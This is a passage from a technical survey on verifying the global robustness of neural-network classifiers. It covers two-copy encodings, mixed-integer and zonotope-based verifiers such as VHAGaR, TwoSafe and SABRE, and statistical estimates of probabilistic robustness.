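Using two copies of the network only doubles the number of variables. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 500 ReLUs and 10 outputs needs 1,794 variables if each ReLU has one for its input and one for its output, so two copies need 3,588. Modern solvers can handle a purely linear problem with that many variables.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. A ReLU is stable over a region if its input never changes sign there. A stable ReLU either returns its input throughout the region or returns zero throughout it, so the verifier can treat it as linear. If the sign can change, the ReLU is unstable, and a complete verifier may have to consider both cases. With k unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases.

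In the toy network, both ReLUs are stable in the square of radius 0.05 around (0.6, 0.4), so checking local robustness there involves one linear case. Two copies restricted to that square would also have only one. Over the whole domain, the input to the first ReLU ranges from −10 to 10 and the input to the second from −4 to 6, so both are unstable. One copy then has 4 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and two copies have 16.

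The effect is much larger in realistic networks. Suppose a network has 300 ReLUs, of which 20 are unstable near a typical image and 250 are unstable over the whole domain:

| Region | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around one image | 2²⁰, about a million | 2⁴⁰, about 10¹² |
| Whole domain | 2²⁵⁰, about 10⁷⁵ | 2⁵⁰⁰, about 10¹⁵⁰ |

The second copy doubles the exponent, but the larger region multiplies it by 12.5. These numbers are worst cases, because solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one. Dividing the domain into small boxes would make more ReLUs stable, but halving the range of each of 784 pixels already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

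### Pairs and requirements as small networks

Many verifiers can only check whether a network's output is at least zero for every input in a box. Pairs of nearby inputs don't form a box, because the allowed range of the second input depends on the first. Boetius and Leue solve this by adding two small auxiliary networks, which they construct by hand instead of training.

The first auxiliary network generates the pairs. It takes an input x and a perturbation t, each from its own box, and returns x and x + t, with the sum clipped to the domain. For the toy network, the pixels range from 0 to 1 and the perturbations from −0.05 to 0.05. If x₁ = 0.98 and t₁ = 0.05, the second copy receives 1 instead of 1.03. The auxiliary network produces every allowed pair and no others. Clipping needs only minimums and maximums, which ReLUs can compute exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

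The second auxiliary network takes the results and returns a number that is at least zero exactly when the pair meets the requirement. "And" becomes a minimum and "or" becomes a maximum. In the toy example, a pair is acceptable if the first margin is at most m or the second copy still prefers cat to dog, so the network computes:

max(m − (cat − dog), cat′ − dog′).

For the pair found above, this is max(−0.3, −0.2) = −0.2 when m = 0.5, so the pair is a violation. When m = 1.1, it is 0.3, so the pair is acceptable. Boetius and Leue give similar formulas for the score-based and abstention-based definitions of global robustness. For a Lipschitz requirement, the second auxiliary network must also receive the inputs, because the permitted change in the output depends on the distance between the inputs.

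They prove that the original network satisfies the requirement on pairs exactly when the composed network's output is at least zero throughout the box. The method also works with more than two copies. For example, they use one copy for each possible ethnicity to check that a person's ethnicity never affects a decision.

The verifier has to accept networks whose layers branch and rejoin. Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on bound propagation, as one that could already do so in 2023. They ran no experiments, and their encoding leaves the unstable ReLUs as they are. The encoding is useful mainly because it lets researchers apply general-purpose verifiers and compare them with specialized ones. Fukuda and colleagues have since developed a branch-and-bound method for requirements on pairs and tested it on score-based global robustness.

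### Adding confidence to Marabou

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues built a verifier for their asymmetric confidence-based property on top of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou is complete for networks made of linear functions, ReLUs and maximums. For each class, they ran a query on two copies of the network to check whether the first copy could confidently predict that class while the second predicted another.

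Marabou can't handle the exponentials in softmax, so they needed an approximation. For the top class, the confidence depends mainly on the margin. If sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and there are n classes, then:

sigmoid(margin − ln(n − 1)) ≤ confidence ≤ sigmoid(margin).

The lower bound is exact if all the other classes have equal scores. The upper bound is exact if there are only two classes, and nearly exact if all but one of the other classes have very low scores. For the toy scores 2, 1 and −1, the bounds are 0.576 and 0.731, and the true confidence is 0.705. Athavale and colleagues use the lower bound and replace the sigmoid curve with 35 straight segments, each within 0.005 of the curve.

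They prove that the approximation is too low by at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus twice the error of the segments. The formula gives 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To guarantee robustness above a confidence of 0.9 in a three-class network, the verifier therefore has to check every pair whose approximate confidence exceeds about 0.73. If it finds no violation, the guarantee is sound. If it finds one, the true confidence may be below 0.9, so the counterexample may be false.

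For ten classes the formula gives 0.5, so a threshold of 0.99 would require a check at 0.49. But the soundness proof only covers approximate confidences above 0.5. This method therefore can't certify standard ten-class image classifiers, and Athavale and colleagues restrict it to networks with two to five outputs.

They tested four networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on data about credit risk, income, law students and criminal defendants. For the last three, they proved robustness at confidence thresholds above 0.5, in at most 50 seconds per query. For the credit network, they used binary search to find the lowest threshold at which they could prove robustness. The search starts at 0.5, moves to 0.75 if it finds a counterexample, and keeps halving the remaining range until the answer is accurate to 0.05. It returned 0.75 after 45 seconds, although, as explained earlier, probably no input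 reaches that confidence.

Proving that no counterexample exists can take much longer than finding one. Athavale and colleagues also used the verifier to check whether changing only a defendant's ethnicity could change a confident prediction about reoffending. It found a counterexample in 26 seconds at a confidence threshold of 0.99, but took nearly three hours to prove that there was none at 0.999. The counterexample's true confidence was 0.969, so whether the network is fair at thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999 remains open.

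Later tests were less favourable. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* reports that some queries took minutes when its researchers tried to reproduce the published times, even after they had consulted the original team. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues reran the verifier on larger networks, with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. At a radius of 0.001, it gave these results for the asymmetric property:

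| Network's task | Inputs | ReLUs | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 2 | Proof in about 2 seconds |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 5 | False counterexamples at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, timeout at 0.99 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 5 | Timeout |
| Recognizing activities from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 6 | Out of memory |

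The networks from 2024 reportedly have at most 15 ReLUs, and the reported softmax error for five classes is up to 0.40, slightly more than the formula gives. The approximation can fail before size becomes the main obstacle, as it did for the particle classifier, where finding the false counterexamples took less than two seconds.

### The lowest margin that guarantees robustness

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid softmax by using the margin. Their verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the minimal globally robust bound, which is the lowest margin above which a given perturbation can never change the class. This definition has a "for all" over infinitely many images, which standard optimization solvers can't handle. VHAGaR therefore looks for the highest-margin image whose class the perturbation can still change. The minimal bound lies just above that image's margin. In the toy network with a radius of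 0.05, the image is (0.6, 0.4), with a margin of 1.

VHAGaR writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, which combines linear constraints with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets one such variable, a. If its input p lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output z has to satisfy:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ p, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ p − l·(1 − a).

These constraints force z = p when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. With two copies of the network, each unstable ReLU has two binary variables a, one per copy.

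While it runs, the solver maintains a lower and an upper bound on the answer. Every pair it finds that violates robustness raises the lower bound, and every proof that no violation exists above some margin lowers the upper bound. If time runs out, the true answer lies between the two, and the size of the gap measures how much is still undecided.

VHAGaR speeds up the search by using dependencies between the copies. If the perturbation turns one pixel black, any first-layer unit that isn't connected to this pixel has the same value in both copies, so one variable can replace two. In an example with four convolutional units, three are unaffected. The fourth has a positive weight on the pixel, so its value can't rise when the pixel turns black, which rules out further combinations. VHAGaR passes such relations on to later layers where it can, and otherwise may solve a smaller optimization problem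 to compare a unit with its counterpart in the other copy.

Attacks provide a good lower bound early in the main search. An ordinary attack searches for a harmful perturbation of a given image, but here the image is unknown too. VHAGaR starts from up to 10,000 images with a wide range of margins, some from the dataset and some random. It uses gradients to adjust the images and their perturbations together, raising the margins of the original images while pushing the perturbed versions into another class. The solver can ignore any combination that can't exceed the best margin found. If a ReLU is active in more than 95% of the successful attacks, the solver tries that setting first.

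Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each search covered one pair of classes, such as 2 and 3, and had a three-hour limit. The average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, which they had extended with a binary search. VHAGaR was also 130.6 times faster than Marabou on average. It was 78.6 times faster than the same program without dependencies and attacks. Most of that gain came from the dependencies, since leaving out only the attacks made VHAGaR 1.7 times slower.

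The gaps appear to be in raw units of the margin, whose highest possible value ranges from 3.3 to 147 across networks, so the averages depend mostly on the networks with large scores. In the main results, all of Marabou's average upper bounds were above the highest margin any image can have, so they ruled out nothing. Capping them at that margin would have reduced Marabou's average gap to roughly 60, still about thirty times VHAGaR's.

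Individual bounds can show which mistakes an attacker could cause. For one digit classifier, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen considered an attack that blackens a 5×5 square. The attack can't make the classifier read a 5 as a 4 if the 5 has a margin above 2, but ruling out a 0 requires a margin above 13.

### How many inputs the guarantee covers

Once the minimal bound is known, a deployed system runs the network once per input, answers if the margin is above the bound, and otherwise refuses. This gives the same guarantee as the wrapper with r = ε, but the slow part of the verification happens before deployment.

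The guarantee is useful only if enough real inputs have margins above the bound. If a perturbation can turn any image into any other, the minimal bound lies just above the highest margin the network can produce, so the guarantee holds but covers no images.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore compare each bound with the highest margin of any image in the dataset. The table gives some of their results as percentages of that margin, averaged over pairs of classes. Where VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds differ, the table gives both.

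| Network | Perturbation | Minimal bound | Highest margin in dataset | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Black 5×5 square in a corner | 9% | 30% | 0.8 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Black 9×9 square near the centre | 36% | 30% | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | ℓ∞, radius 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | ℓ∞, radius 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Shift by 1 to 3 pixels each way | 99% | 42% | 3.5 |
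| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Any change to a patch of up to 3×3 pixels | 14–22% | 43% | 51 |

For the black square in the corner, the guarantee covers images with margins between 9% and 30%. For the larger square near the centre, the average bound is higher than the highest margin in the dataset, so the guarantee typically covers none of the images in the dataset. Across all the tests, the upper bound on the answer was between 0.02 and 3.1 times the highest margin, with an average of 0.9. A ratio below 1 means that the guarantee covers at least one image, but possibly only one.

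Network size alone doesn't determine how hard the search is. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the search finished in about five minutes for the network with 2,077 neurons but still had a wide gap after three hours for the one with 550.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen find the high bounds for small shifts counterintuitive. They may be partly explained by the fact that the bounds must also hold for meaningless images, such as a fine checkerboard. Moving the checkerboard by one pixel swaps its black and white squares, while the same shift barely changes a handwritten digit.

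Checking only real images has the opposite problem, because the dataset doesn't contain every realistic digit. For the black square near the centre, a search through 70,000 images found violations only up to a margin of 9%, while VHAGaR found them up to 36%. The true limit for realistic digits could lie anywhere between 9% and 36%.

A verifier can at least check that some input exceeds the threshold. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* does this for networks made of Boolean gates, such as NAND, instead of weighted sums. Each class has its own block of output gates, and the confidence is the share of all active output gates that belong to the winning class. The confidence condition can therefore be encoded exactly, without approximating softmax, and a solver for Boolean formulas can search two copies of the network. The unreachable thresholds mentioned earlier were for census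 data with two income classes. In a version with five classes, valid inputs reached the threshold in some networks.

One such input is still weak evidence, because it may look nothing like real data. The share of test inputs classified correctly with a margin or confidence above the threshold is more informative. Measuring it takes one run per input, and it can be compared directly with certified accuracy at the same radius.

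## Tracking the difference between two runs

An exact search over two copies of a network can take exponential time, so faster verifiers compute bounds instead, as interval arithmetic does for a single copy. Bounding each copy separately works badly because it ignores how close the two inputs are. Several verifiers avoid this by bounding the difference between the copies at every layer.

### Why separate bounds are too wide

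Athavale and colleagues illustrate the problem in their 2026 paper with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output is z₁ + z₂. Suppose each input differs between two runs by at most 0.1, and we want to know how far apart the two outputs can be.

Interval arithmetic puts z₁ between 0 and 2 and z₂ between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 3. The same holds for the second copy, and subtracting one range from the other puts the difference between −3 and 3. The true limits are −0.2 and 0.2. Better bounds on each copy would hardly help, because the output's true range is 0 to 2. Even exact bounds would put the difference between −2 and 2, and they would do the same with a radius of 0.0001.

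Let Δ be a value in the first run minus the same value in the second. Δx₁ and Δx₂ are between −0.1 and 0.1. The inputs to the two ReLUs differ by Δx₁ + Δx₂ and Δx₁ − Δx₂, both between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each ReLU's output differs by at most 0.2 and the network's output by at most 0.4. This bound is twice the true limit, but it shrinks in proportion to the radius.

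The idea comes from *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020), which addresses the related problem of proving that a compressed network gives nearly the same outputs as the original on the same inputs. The paper tested existing verifiers on proving that a network agrees with an identical copy of itself. One ran for several hours without an answer, and another could not have succeeded in any amount of time. ReluDiff took less than a second, because the differences it tracks all start at zero and stay there.

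### Rules for each layer

An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds constants b. If both copies have the same weights, the constants cancel:

(Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′).

This rule is exact. Comparing two different networks requires extra terms for the differences between their weights and constants, but those terms are zero here because both runs use the same network.

ReLU is harder, because the difference between its outputs depends on the inputs themselves as well as on how far apart they are. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.3 give outputs 0.2 apart, 0.1 and −0.1 give outputs 0.1 apart, and −0.3 and −0.5 both give 0. All we can say in general is that the output difference lies between zero and the input difference. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, enclose all these possibilities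 between two straight lines. If the input difference Δ ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then:

l(u − Δ)/(u − l) ≤ output difference ≤ u(Δ − l)/(u − l).

For l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, this means the output difference is within 0.1 of Δ/2. Keeping the formula, instead of just its highest and lowest values, lets some changes cancel in later layers. In the two-unit network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU changes nothing and Δz₁ = Δx₁ + Δx₂. For the second, Δz₂ is within 0.1 of (Δx₁ − Δx₂)/2. The difference between the outputs is therefore within 0.1 of 1.5Δx₁ + 0.5Δx₂, so it lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

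Reluplex and other early verifiers linked the two copies of the network only at their inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues' interleaving encoding adds a difference variable for every hidden unit. They compare the two encodings on a small network whose output can change by at most 0.2. Using linear approximations of the ReLUs, they bound this change between −2.85 and 1.5 when only the inputs and outputs are linked, and between −0.275 and 0.275 when every unit is linked.

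The encoding made score-based global robustness practical for much larger networks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, exact solvers could not finish analyzing a network with 64 hidden neurons in a day, while their method handled a digit classifier with 5,824 hidden neurons in 3.5 hours. On the smaller networks, where they could compute the exact answer, their bounds were between 13% and 40% too high. For the largest network, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, they proved that one of the scores can change by at most 1.52. An attack on the dataset's images changed that score by 0.52, so the true maximum is between these values.

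They also used such a bound to verify a cruise controller that estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. At the same radius, the estimate changes by at most 0.057. Adding 0.073 for the network's largest error on recorded images gives 0.130, and the controller is safe as long as the total error stays below 0.14. The 0.057 bound is proved for every image in a specified range, but the 0.073 is only measured, so the safety proof assumes that the network won't make a larger error on a new, unperturbed image.

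In 2024, Debangshu Banerjee, Changming Xu and Gagandeep Singh introduced RaVeN, a verifier that also considers whether each copy's ReLU is active. As Fukuda and colleagues explain, if a unit is inactive in both runs, its output difference is zero, however much its inputs differ. If it is active in both, the output difference equals the input difference. If it is active in only one, the output difference is the active run's value, negated if that is the second run. The verifier needs the straight-line approximation only when it can't determine which case applies.

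### How TwoSafe represents a pair of inputs

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues released TwoSafe, which applies difference bounds to confidence-based global robustness. It builds on VeryDiff, a tool that Teuber, Kern and colleagues developed in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) to compare two networks.

Both tools represent sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre and a number of generators, which are directions in which a point can move away from the centre. Each generator has a coefficient that can take any value from −1 to 1. For example, the two inputs of the small network can be written as x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5p₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5p₂. An affine layer turns a zonotope into another zonotope without any loss. An unstable ReLU requires an approximation, which adds a new generator for the error. In the two-unit network:

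z₂ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25 + 0.25e,

where e is the new coefficient. Unlike separate intervals, this formula still records how z₂ depends on the inputs.

TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each run and one for the difference between them. The hard part is choosing the initial ones. VeryDiff compares networks on identical inputs, so it can start both runs from the same zonotope and set the difference to zero. Global robustness involves two different inputs, and the obvious ways to describe them all have a flaw. For one input between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1, they are:

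| First run, x | Second run, x′ | Difference | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.1q | Unsound: x and x′ are always equal, so the pair 0 and 0.1 is missing |
| 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5q | 0.5p − 0.5q | Too loose: the difference can be as large as 1 |
| 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5q | 0.1w | Too loose: the difference has no connection to x or x′ |
| 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p + 0.1q | −0.1q | Too loose: x′ can be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1 |
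| 0.5 + 0.4p | 0.5 + 0.4p + 0.1q | −0.1q | Unsound: x can't be below 0.1 or above 0.9 |

TwoSafe uses one shared generator and two separate ones:

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05s
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05t
x − x′ = 0.05s − 0.05t

The shared coefficient p moves both inputs to the same part of the range, and s and t then move each of them by up to half the radius. Athavale and colleagues call the result a halo zonotope, because the separate generators surround each shared point with a small region of possible inputs. They proved in the proof checker Isabelle that this encoding contains every pair within the range and the radius, and no others.

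For the two-unit network, the halo encoding again puts the output difference between −0.3 and 0.3. If we ignored the difference zonotope and subtracted the two runs' zonotopes at the end, we would get −0.7 to 0.7. This range is wider because each run has its own error generator for the unstable ReLU, so the two errors can't cancel.

### From score differences to labels

Once TwoSafe has bounded the scores, it still has to show that the labels agree. As shown earlier, a confidence above τ requires a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.20 for τ = 0.9. For every pair of different classes j and k, TwoSafe asks a linear-programming solver for coefficients that meet three conditions:

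1. In the first run, class j leads every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)).
2. In the second run, class k leads every other class by at least the same amount.
3. The difference between the two runs' scores matches the difference zonotope.

If no such coefficients exist for any pair of classes, the symmetric property holds. This property requires the two runs to agree only when both are confident. For the asymmetric property, the second condition requires only that k has the highest score.

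The confidence threshold makes difference bounds useful here. Suppose the score of j minus the score of k has a proven bound of 3 on how much it can change between the runs. At τ = 0.9, a violation of the symmetric property would require this difference to go from at least 2.20 to at most −2.20, a change of about 4.4, so no violation is possible. A change of only 2.20 could violate the asymmetric property, and the bound doesn't rule that out. At τ = 0.99, the required margin is 4.60, so the same bound proves both properties. With no threshold, the first run's margin could be close to zero, and any change might reverse it. This is why Teuber and colleagues found that difference bounds did not help to prove that two networks always give the same label, and they added a confidence threshold to their own definition.

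The margin condition also admits some pairs whose confidence is too low. With five classes, an input with a margin of 2.20 may have a confidence of only 0.69. So when the solver finds a solution, TwoSafe runs the network on that pair of inputs to check whether the violation is real. Teuber and colleagues prove that this approximation is always more precise than the 35-segment one in Athavale and colleagues' 2024 verifier, and it improves as τ rises. Even with ten classes, a margin of 4.60 guarantees a confidence of at least 0.91, so the approximation no longer rules out standard image classifiers, although Athavale and colleagues did not test any.

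### Splitting without losing pairs

If the solver finds only a false counterexample, TwoSafe divides the problem in two and tries again with tighter bounds. Dividing the input range at 0.5 and checking each half separately would be unsound, because the inputs 0.49 and 0.51 would never be compared. The grid of boxes for the collision avoidance network had the same flaw.

TwoSafe divides the range of a coefficient instead. The inputs range from 0 to 0.55 when p is between −1 and 0, and from 0.45 to 1 when p is between 0 and 1. These ranges overlap by exactly the radius, so every permitted pair lies in at least one of them. The pair 0.49 and 0.51 lies in both. TwoSafe can also divide the ranges of s and t, and it uses a heuristic to pick the coefficient that seems to affect the output most.

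Athavale and colleagues also checked this step in Isabelle. The machine-checked proofs cover the mathematics of the encoding and the splitting, but not the program or the floating-point solver it calls. TwoSafe is also incomplete, so it may run out of time without an answer.

### What TwoSafe could prove

The 2024 verifier had only worked on networks with up to 15 ReLUs. The largest network TwoSafe verified has 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs, and recognizes activities such as walking from wearable sensor data. This is a big step for properties based on softmax confidence, but not for global robustness in general, since Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had already analysed networks with up to 2,077 neurons using a margin threshold.

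The table gives a selection of TwoSafe's results. "Undecided" means that it reached the two-hour limit or ran out of memory.

| Network | Radius | τ | Asymmetric property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier, 80 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.7 | Undecided | Undecided |
| | 0.001 | 0.8 | Undecided | Proved in 58 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved in 0.7 s | Proved in 38 s |
| ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | Undecided | Proved in 6,914 s |
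| | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved in 6,742 s | Proved in 6,355 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved in 182 s | Proved in 146 s |
| Activity recognition, 500 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.4 s | Proved in 11 s |
| | 0.01 | 0.6 | Undecided | Refuted in 11 s |
| | 0.01 | 0.8 | Undecided | Undecided |
| | 0.01 | 0.9 | Undecided | Proved in 11 s |
| | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved in 2.5 s | Proved in 7 s |

Network size does not predict verification difficulty well here. The activity network is the largest of the three, but TwoSafe verified it in seconds without splitting, whereas ACAS Xu needed up to 168,798 splits for the symmetric property. ACAS Xu has six hidden layers, which gives errors more layers to build up through. The activity network was also trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

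Some of the undecided entries follow from the others. The counterexample for the activity network at τ = 0.6 is a pair of nearby inputs with different labels and more than 60% confidence in both, so it also refutes the asymmetric property. By the midpoint argument, the proof of the asymmetric property at radius 0.01 and τ = 0.99 also establishes the symmetric property at radius 0.02. The inputs range from −1 to 1, so this radius allows all 561 of them to change at once by up to 1% of the range.

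The ACAS Xu results are much weaker than they look because they cover only part of the network's domain. Athavale and colleagues let the two angles vary over an interval of length 1, but restricted each speed to an interval of length 0.05 and the distance to one of length 0.08. The proofs may also be vacuous because, as mentioned earlier, the search for confident inputs found none here.

For the activity network and the particle classifier, the domain is the full range of every input, and the search did find confident inputs. But Athavale and colleagues don't report whether those inputs have different labels, so the symmetric property could still hold trivially.

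### Splitting on the sign of a difference

SABRE, a verifier that Fukuda and colleagues presented in August 2026, uses difference bounds to verify score-based global robustness. It first runs RaVeN. If RaVeN's bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem differently from ordinary branch and bound.

SABRE splits on whether a unit's input is larger in the first run or the second, whereas an ordinary verifier splits on whether a ReLU's input in one copy is positive or negative. In the two-unit network, SABRE splits on the sign of Δx₁ − Δx₂. If Δx₁ − Δx₂ ≥ 0, then Δz₂ lies between 0 and Δx₁ − Δx₂, so the output difference lies between Δx₁ + Δx₂ and 2Δx₁, both of which are between −0.2 and 0.2. The other case gives the same limits, so a single split reduces the bound from 0.3 to the exact value of 0.2.

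The bound can remain approximate even after SABRE has split on every unit, because knowing which run has the larger input doesn't determine whether the ReLU is active. SABRE therefore gives up completeness in exchange for faster progress on each split.

Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN solved 115, and the table shows how many more the splitting methods solved. The entry for "Ordinary splitting" is a range because it covers two versions that split on single ReLUs.

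| Network's task | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by ordinary splitting | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 9–12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23–27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6–8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 28–31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 23–24 | 33 |

SABRE added 204 in total, so together with RaVeN it solved 319, or 39%. Much of the gain depends on which units SABRE splits. It chooses them by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound. A version that chose units at random added only 116.

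CIFAR-10 is the exception, apparently because of the radius. At a radius of 1/256, SABRE added 5 problems and ordinary splitting added 16, but at 3/256, SABRE added 8 and ordinary splitting added 4. When two inputs are almost equal, the differences inside the network are already small, so splitting on their signs gains little. Fukuda and colleagues add that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable ReLUs than the others, so each split removes only a small part of the error. They suggest combining both kinds of split, but haven't yet worked out when to switch between them.

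### Whole domains and small regions

In these papers, "global robustness" covers very different domains. For images, Fukuda and colleagues compare only pairs of images within a box around a seed image, in which each pixel differs from the seed by at most 12/256 (about 0.047). This box is smaller than the ball of radius 0.1 used in many local robustness checks.

| Verifier | What it bounds | Largest domain | Largest network |
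|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | Change in each score | All images | 5,824 neurons |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's | Label changes above a margin | All images | 2,077 neurons |
| TwoSafe | Label changes above a confidence | All sensor readings | 500 ReLUs |
| SABRE | Change in one score | Box around a seed image, or a set region for ACAS Xu | 9,518 neurons |

The network sizes are therefore not directly comparable. A small box leaves most ReLUs stable. In one of Fukuda and colleagues' experiments on digits, an average of 406 of the 2,068 ReLUs in the two copies were unstable, whereas nearly all of them could be unstable over the whole image space.

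For labels, a proof about pairs in such a box adds nothing to an ordinary local one, because if a local verifier shows that the whole box gets the seed's label, any two images in it already agree. For scores, a proof about pairs adds a limit, important for controllers, on how much the output changes between any two nearby images in the box, not just between the seed and another image.

Whether a regional proof is useful after deployment depends on how the region was chosen. The ACAS Xu regions are ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so an aircraft's computer can check whether the current situation is inside one and rely on the guarantee only when it is. But a new handwritten digit will almost never fall inside a box around a seed image, because even the closest MNIST test images are much further apart than the width of the largest box.

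## Probabilistic robustness between the local and global worst cases

A single pair of nearby inputs with conflicting labels refutes global robustness, even if the network would never receive either input in practice. Probabilistic robustness instead limits how often a random perturbation changes the label. Engineers can test it on networks far too large for exact verification, but the result applies only to random noise and doesn't guarantee robustness against an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

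### Random perturbations, random inputs and random pairs

Let X be an input drawn from the distribution the system will face. Let δ be a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution, such as the uniform distribution over the ball of radius ε, and let ρ be the failure rate we will tolerate. We can then add probability to the definition of robustness in three places.

Random perturbation, fixed input: P(F(x₀ + δ) ≠ F(x₀)) ≤ ρ.

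Random input, worst perturbation: P(some x′ within ε of X has F(x′) ≠ F(X)) ≤ ρ.

Random input and random perturbation: P(F(X + δ) ≠ F(X)) ≤ ρ.

The temperature network, which outputs "hot" at 70 degrees and above, has a different failure rate under each definition. The radius is 2 degrees, and all readings and perturbations are equally likely.

| What is random | What it weakens | Failure rate |
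|---|---|---|
| The perturbation, at the fixed reading 69.2 | Local robustness: "all perturbations" becomes "most" | 30% |
| The input | Global robustness: "all inputs" becomes "most", but still with every perturbation | 4% |
| The input and the perturbation | Global robustness: "all pairs" becomes "most pairs" | 1% |

At 69.2, the perturbed reading lies between 67.2 and 71.2, and 1.2 of those 4 degrees are labelled "hot". The 4% refers to inputs in the band from 68 to 72, where some perturbation changes the label. Within that band, a random perturbation changes the label a quarter of the time on average, which gives 1% overall. Certified accuracy matches the definition with a random input and a worst-case perturbation, except that it also requires the label to be correct.

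Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a definition over random pairs because they considered local robustness too weak, since it ignores unchecked inputs, and global robustness too strong for any practical network. They draw both X and X′ from the input distribution and compare scores instead of labels:

P(‖f(X) − f(X′)‖ ≤ k‖X − X′‖, given that ‖X − X′‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − ρ.

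The temperature network satisfies this with k = 1 and ρ = 0, because its scores never change faster than the reading. For images, the condition that both inputs come from the real distribution is hard to test with a dataset. No two MNIST test images, for example, are within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 of each other. An evaluator therefore needs a mathematical model of the distribution, and Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard one when the real one is unknown. Their algorithm, which they had not yet tested, joins two copies of the network, computes a region that contains every violating pair, and samples inside that region to estimate the probability of a violation.

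They correctly call their property a hyperproperty, but it isn't a 2-safety property, because one bad pair no longer refutes it. If perturbations vary continuously, any finite set of them has probability zero, so no finite number of runs can refute a limit on how often random perturbations change the label. In this respect it resembles the limit on mean response time in Clarkson and Schneider's theory.

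Suppose instead that the perturbation is worst-case, and the requirement is that at most 2% of readings have a conflicting neighbour. The two runs (69.5, normal) and (70.5, hot) refute it. Every reading from 68.5 to 71.5 is within 2 degrees of both, so it must conflict with one of them, and these readings alone make up 3% of all readings.

### How many runs are enough

Evidence of robustness to random perturbations is usually statistical. If a perturbation changes the label with probability q, then n independent perturbations all leave it unchanged with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. If 3,000 perturbations all leave the label unchanged, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper bound on q after n perturbations with no label change is about 3/n.

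The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, which is the main attraction of sampling. But it requires independent draws from the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, an evaluator needs 299 runs if none fail. If one fails, the evaluator needs 473, and each further failure raises the number again.

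A failure rate of 0.1% may still be far too high. At that rate, a camera system that classifies 30 images per second would fail every 33 seconds on average. To average less than one failure in 1,000 hours, it needs a rate below one in 108 million, and showing that would take over 300 million runs without a failure.

### Rare failures

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs by breaking a rare event into a series of common ones. For each perturbed input, they compute how close the network is to a violation: the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. The label changes when this number reaches zero. The method, called adaptive multi-level splitting, works as follows:

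1. Draw 10,000 perturbed inputs and keep the 10% closest to a violation.
2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it further from a violation than the cut-off.
3. Repeat until some of the inputs are violations, then multiply the shares kept in each round.

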